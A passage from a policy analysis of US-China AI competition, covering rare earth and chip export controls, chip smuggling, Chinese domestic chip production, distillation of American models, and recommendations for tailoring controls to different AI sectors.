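China paused its new rare earth controls and some of its dual-use export controls for a year in November 2025, then extended each pause by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the first extension on 9 November, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported the second on 24 November. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted that the ban on military sales stayed in place. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but left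 the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

China's April 2025 export licences matter most for robots because they cover dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers add one or the other to neodymium magnets so that the magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot. That month, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the magnet licensing was affecting production of the Optimus robot. The truce of November 2025 did not cover these licences, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out at the time.

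Beijing's legal reasoning resembles Washington's. The October order, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), cites national security and covers goods that foreign companies make with Chinese materials, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology.

### American limits on Chinese cars and drones

The United States also keeps some Chinese products out. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bars the sale of cars with Chinese connectivity or automated-driving software starting with the 2027 model year, and of cars with Chinese connectivity hardware starting with the 2030 model year. Chinese driverless taxi companies therefore can't bring their own systems to American cities. Waymo can still use its Chinese-built vans because it adds its own software.

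In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their main components. Shops can still sell models that already had approval.

These import rules protect American buyers from possible spying and give American companies a market without DJI or Baidu. They don't make Chinese drones or cars worse or affect their sales in other countries. The drone rule may also raise costs for American drone makers that buy foreign motors and batteries.

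### From a chip ban to a weaker model

A chip ban makes a Chinese model worse only if it leaves the developer with fewer usable chips, the shortage slows the developer's work, and nothing else makes up for the lost work. Each step takes time, and the ban loses some of its effect along the way.

Stockpiles cause the first delay in the effect of export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips made for the Chinese market that Washington had banned from sale there more than a year before V3 came out. Chips keep working for years after a ban, so the ban mainly slows the growth of a country's chip supply.

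Suppose Chinese companies have two million H100-equivalents and would buy another two million a year if they could, but controls hold them to 800,000 a year from all sources. After one year they have 2.8 million instead of four million, or 70%. After three years they have 4.4 million instead of eight million, or 55%. If research compute falls in proportion, the formula Tadepalli used implies that their algorithmic progress would be 85% as fast as it would be without controls after one year (0.70^0.45) and 76% as fast after three (0.55^0.45). The controls would slow progress more each year, provided the leaks don't grow.

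The leaks include rented chips abroad, smuggling and domestic production, as well as the efficient designs and distillation described earlier.

If export controls lead to a weaker model, their effect on a contest depends on whether the model's users care about the difference. A company whose model is a few months behind may lose a contract for coding agents, but a shopper asking a chatbot for a recipe won't notice the delay.

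### What the evidence shows

Chinese developers say they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. His remark suggests that a chip shortage can hurt research even when it first appears as difficulty serving customers. Developers have a reason to blame chips for weak results, but DeepSeek's admission is fairly specific and appears in a technical document.

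China's domestic output of AI chips is growing. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those, according to Chan's April 2026 testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Before 2023, Nvidia held 90% or more of the market. Chinese companies have gained share partly because their chips have improved and partly because Nvidia's best chips are not available in China.

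According to Chan, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. It rates the chip at about half the H100's processing power, so a full year's production would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost a fifth of China's total at the end of 2025, but tiny compared with Nvidia's output.

China's main obstacle is chip manufacturing. Chan reports that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers want to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, but they still have trouble making enough working chips without EUV machines. SMIC has begun to test a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV system, but it is probably years from commercial use.

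Smuggling makes every estimate less certain. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Nvidia has not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and the Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). McGuire, who thinks Nvidia's checks failed badly, says Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money when it became an approved Nvidia partner in 2023, yet then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, with Alibaba as its main customer.

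The testimony confirmed that smuggling happens, but Huang did not give the number of diverted chips, which McGuire considers the most important question of the hearings. The range of Epoch AI's estimate, given earlier, therefore remains very wide, from a modest leak to the largest single source of Chinese compute.

Controls also have costs at home. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and three other economists, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. Together, the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and many also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The study found no sign that they replaced those customers with ones at home or in friendly countries. It covers controls on many technologies, so it is better evidence about what controls cost suppliers than about how they affect Chinese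 AI.

The evidence fits a moderate effect from export controls, because Chinese companies' smaller budgets also explain part of the shortage. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they could not have matched American spending.

### Where a limit on chips would bite

The table lists the scarcest inputs in each area and the likely effect of limiting China's AI chips.

| Area | Scarce input | Who controls it | Would a chip limit bite? |
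|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Compute for training and research | The United States, with allies that make chips and tools | Partly, since efficient designs and distillation make up much of the loss |
| Coding and agents | Compute for reinforcement learning and long sessions | The United States and the same allies | Yes, more than in any other area |
| Video | Compute for serving, and good footage | The United States controls the chips, and companies in both countries hold footage | Yes for prices and waiting times, less for quality |
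| Robots | Motors, gears, magnets and recordings of robots at work | China makes most of the parts, and both countries make recordings | Hardly |
| Driverless cars | Cheap vehicles, permits and a long safety record | China has the cheap vehicles, and local governments grant the permits | A little, in training and simulation |
| Open-weight adoption | Strong models that anyone can download | Chinese developers | Slowly, because users run the models on their own chips |

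A laboratory with 10% fewer chips works somewhat more slowly, but a robot maker that lacks one type of magnet can't finish its robots. Chinese controls on magnets can therefore do more sudden damage to robotics than American controls on chips can do to language models, although robot makers may find another supplier or redesign the motor within a year or two.

Chip limits also affect training models and serving users differently. A training run needs thousands of chips that work closely together for weeks, so a government can try to prevent it by limiting large clusters. Companies can serve users from many smaller sites, and older chips with fast memory work well for this. Fast memory made the H20 more useful to Chinese companies than its processing power suggests.

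The effect of the November limit on rented chips depends heavily on the area of AI. ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 needed 41.4 seconds on one Nvidia L20 to make a five-second clip, and an H100 has about eight times the L20's rated processing power. If speed rises in proportion to processing power, 760 H100s could make about 13 million such clips a day. Newer models make longer clips with sound and probably need far more computing power, but even if each clip took ten times as much, the same chips could make about 1.3 million a day.

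Agents would reach the limit much sooner. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights fills most of the memory in a server with eight 80 GB chips. The same 760 chips make up 95 of these servers. If each could handle 50 sessions at once, fewer than 5,000 people could use the agent at the same time. The figure of 50 sessions is an assumption, and the true number depends on the length of the sessions.

A shortage of chips for serving models also gives developers a reason to release their weights. American controls may therefore have helped Chinese open-weight models spread. Many of the foreign companies that run those models use Nvidia chips that they can buy freely.

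### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of controls argue that a delay is valuable even if China eventually catches up. Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by saying "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On that view, a well-timed delay of a year could decide the race. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a narrower argument at the same hearing, that China's military should not be able to use American technology against the United States. Her argument applies whether there is one race or several.

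Chan told Congress that controls have slowed China's AI in the near term but may speed up its chipmaking over the medium and long term. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei chips, which had poor software, when they could buy Nvidia's. Now they have to, and every large customer helps Huawei find faults and pay for the next design. Chinese laboratories also write software for domestic chips, which makes it easier for others to switch. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors.

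It is hard to know how much of this China would have done without the controls. Chan notes that in 2014 Beijing set out its plan to lead the chip industry, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Beijing's limits on the H200 show that officials will protect domestic chipmakers even when Washington is willing to allow sales. Controls have probably sped up a policy that already existed, and relaxing them now would not end it.

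Chan's objection is weaker against controls on chipmaking tools because they slow substitution. A Chinese company can switch from Nvidia to Huawei within months if Huawei has chips to sell, but building a replacement for an EUV machine takes many years. The objection still applies, though, since a ban on ASML's machines gives Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market.

The value of export controls depends mainly on how quickly AI advances and spreads. If AI takes over most AI research in the next two or three years, slowing China now is worth a great deal, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2032 would come too late to matter. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, a few months' lead in models is worth less than the customers Nvidia loses, and China would end up with its own chips as well as its lead in robots. Nobody knows yet which will happen, so there is reason to prefer controls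 that would be useful in both cases. Limits on chipmaking tools and on sales to military buyers are better suited to this than frequent changes to which Nvidia chips can be sold to China.

### Responses to distillation

Chip controls are less effective if Chinese developers can train on American models' answers. The developers can get around American companies' terms of service by spreading their requests over many accounts. Chan says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented networks of such accounts and that American laboratories now share information to stop them.

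Small projects are almost impossible to prevent. The Shanghai researchers' training set was about 21 million tokens by the earlier estimate, which would cost about $840 at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. That is an ordinary bill for a business customer. Larger campaigns are easier to see because they send millions of similar requests. Companies can check the identity of heavy users, limit unusual patterns of use and show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which is much less useful for training than the full reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and summaries make it harder for them to check the model's work.

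A government could penalize companies that run such campaigns or deny them access to American cloud services, but it would need good evidence of who was behind the accounts. Chan wants the campaigns stopped but thinks they do not fully explain China's progress, so blocking them would probably widen the gap in language and coding without changing it decisively. Blocking them would have almost no effect on robots, because no American company sells model answers that teach a robot hand to fold a towel.

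### A policy for several contests

A government should first decide what each control is meant to achieve, because the goals conflict and no single rule on chips can meet them all. To stop China from training frontier models, it should limit large clusters, as the November rule does. To weaken Chinese agents and video services, it would also have to restrict chips that are good at running trained models, such as the H20. To keep the world building on American technology, it should sell as many chips as possible. The changing treatment of the H20 and H200 makes more sense as a result of these conflicting goals than as a single strategy.

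Enforcing existing controls would come before new bans. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to count the chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Without that count, officials can't tell whether controls are failing because they are badly designed or because they aren't being enforced. McGuire also points to a gap in the rules, which do not stop sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

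Parts for robots and drones would get as much attention as chips. Suppose a humanoid needs 3 kg of strong magnets at $100 per kilogram. A reserve for 100,000 robots, more than twice as many as the world shipped in the first nine months of 2026, would weigh 300 tonnes and cost $30 million. Even if both the weight and the price were ten times as high, the reserve would cost $3 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions going into data centres. It would help only for a while, because each motor design needs magnets of a particular shape. The larger task is to give new magnet, gear and motor factories outside China enough orders to survive while their costs are still high.

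Negotiators would also weigh the contests against each other. Tighter limits on chips may prompt Beijing to end its pause on mineral controls, which would hurt American robot makers, chip factories and arms manufacturers. Washington need not give up its controls because of that risk, but the harm from a chip rule includes the damage in areas where China can retaliate. Building other sources of magnets makes chip controls easier to keep.

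Some of the most useful measures go beyond export controls. Chan recommends public incentives for strong American open-weight models, faster approval of power plants and grid connections, and more computing power for university researchers. An American open-weight model as good as the best Chinese one would win over more foreign developers than a rule that leaves them only Chinese models to download. Chan also suggests common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use, since criminals can combine models from both countries.

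Finally, each control needs its own test of success. For chips, officials could track the gap between American and Chinese agents, the price and waiting time for Chinese services, and the number of AI chips Chinese factories make. If the gap, prices and waiting times grow while Chinese chip production stays low, the control is giving the United States more time. If the gap closes while Chinese chip production rises quickly, the control is mainly helping Huawei, and the government should change it.
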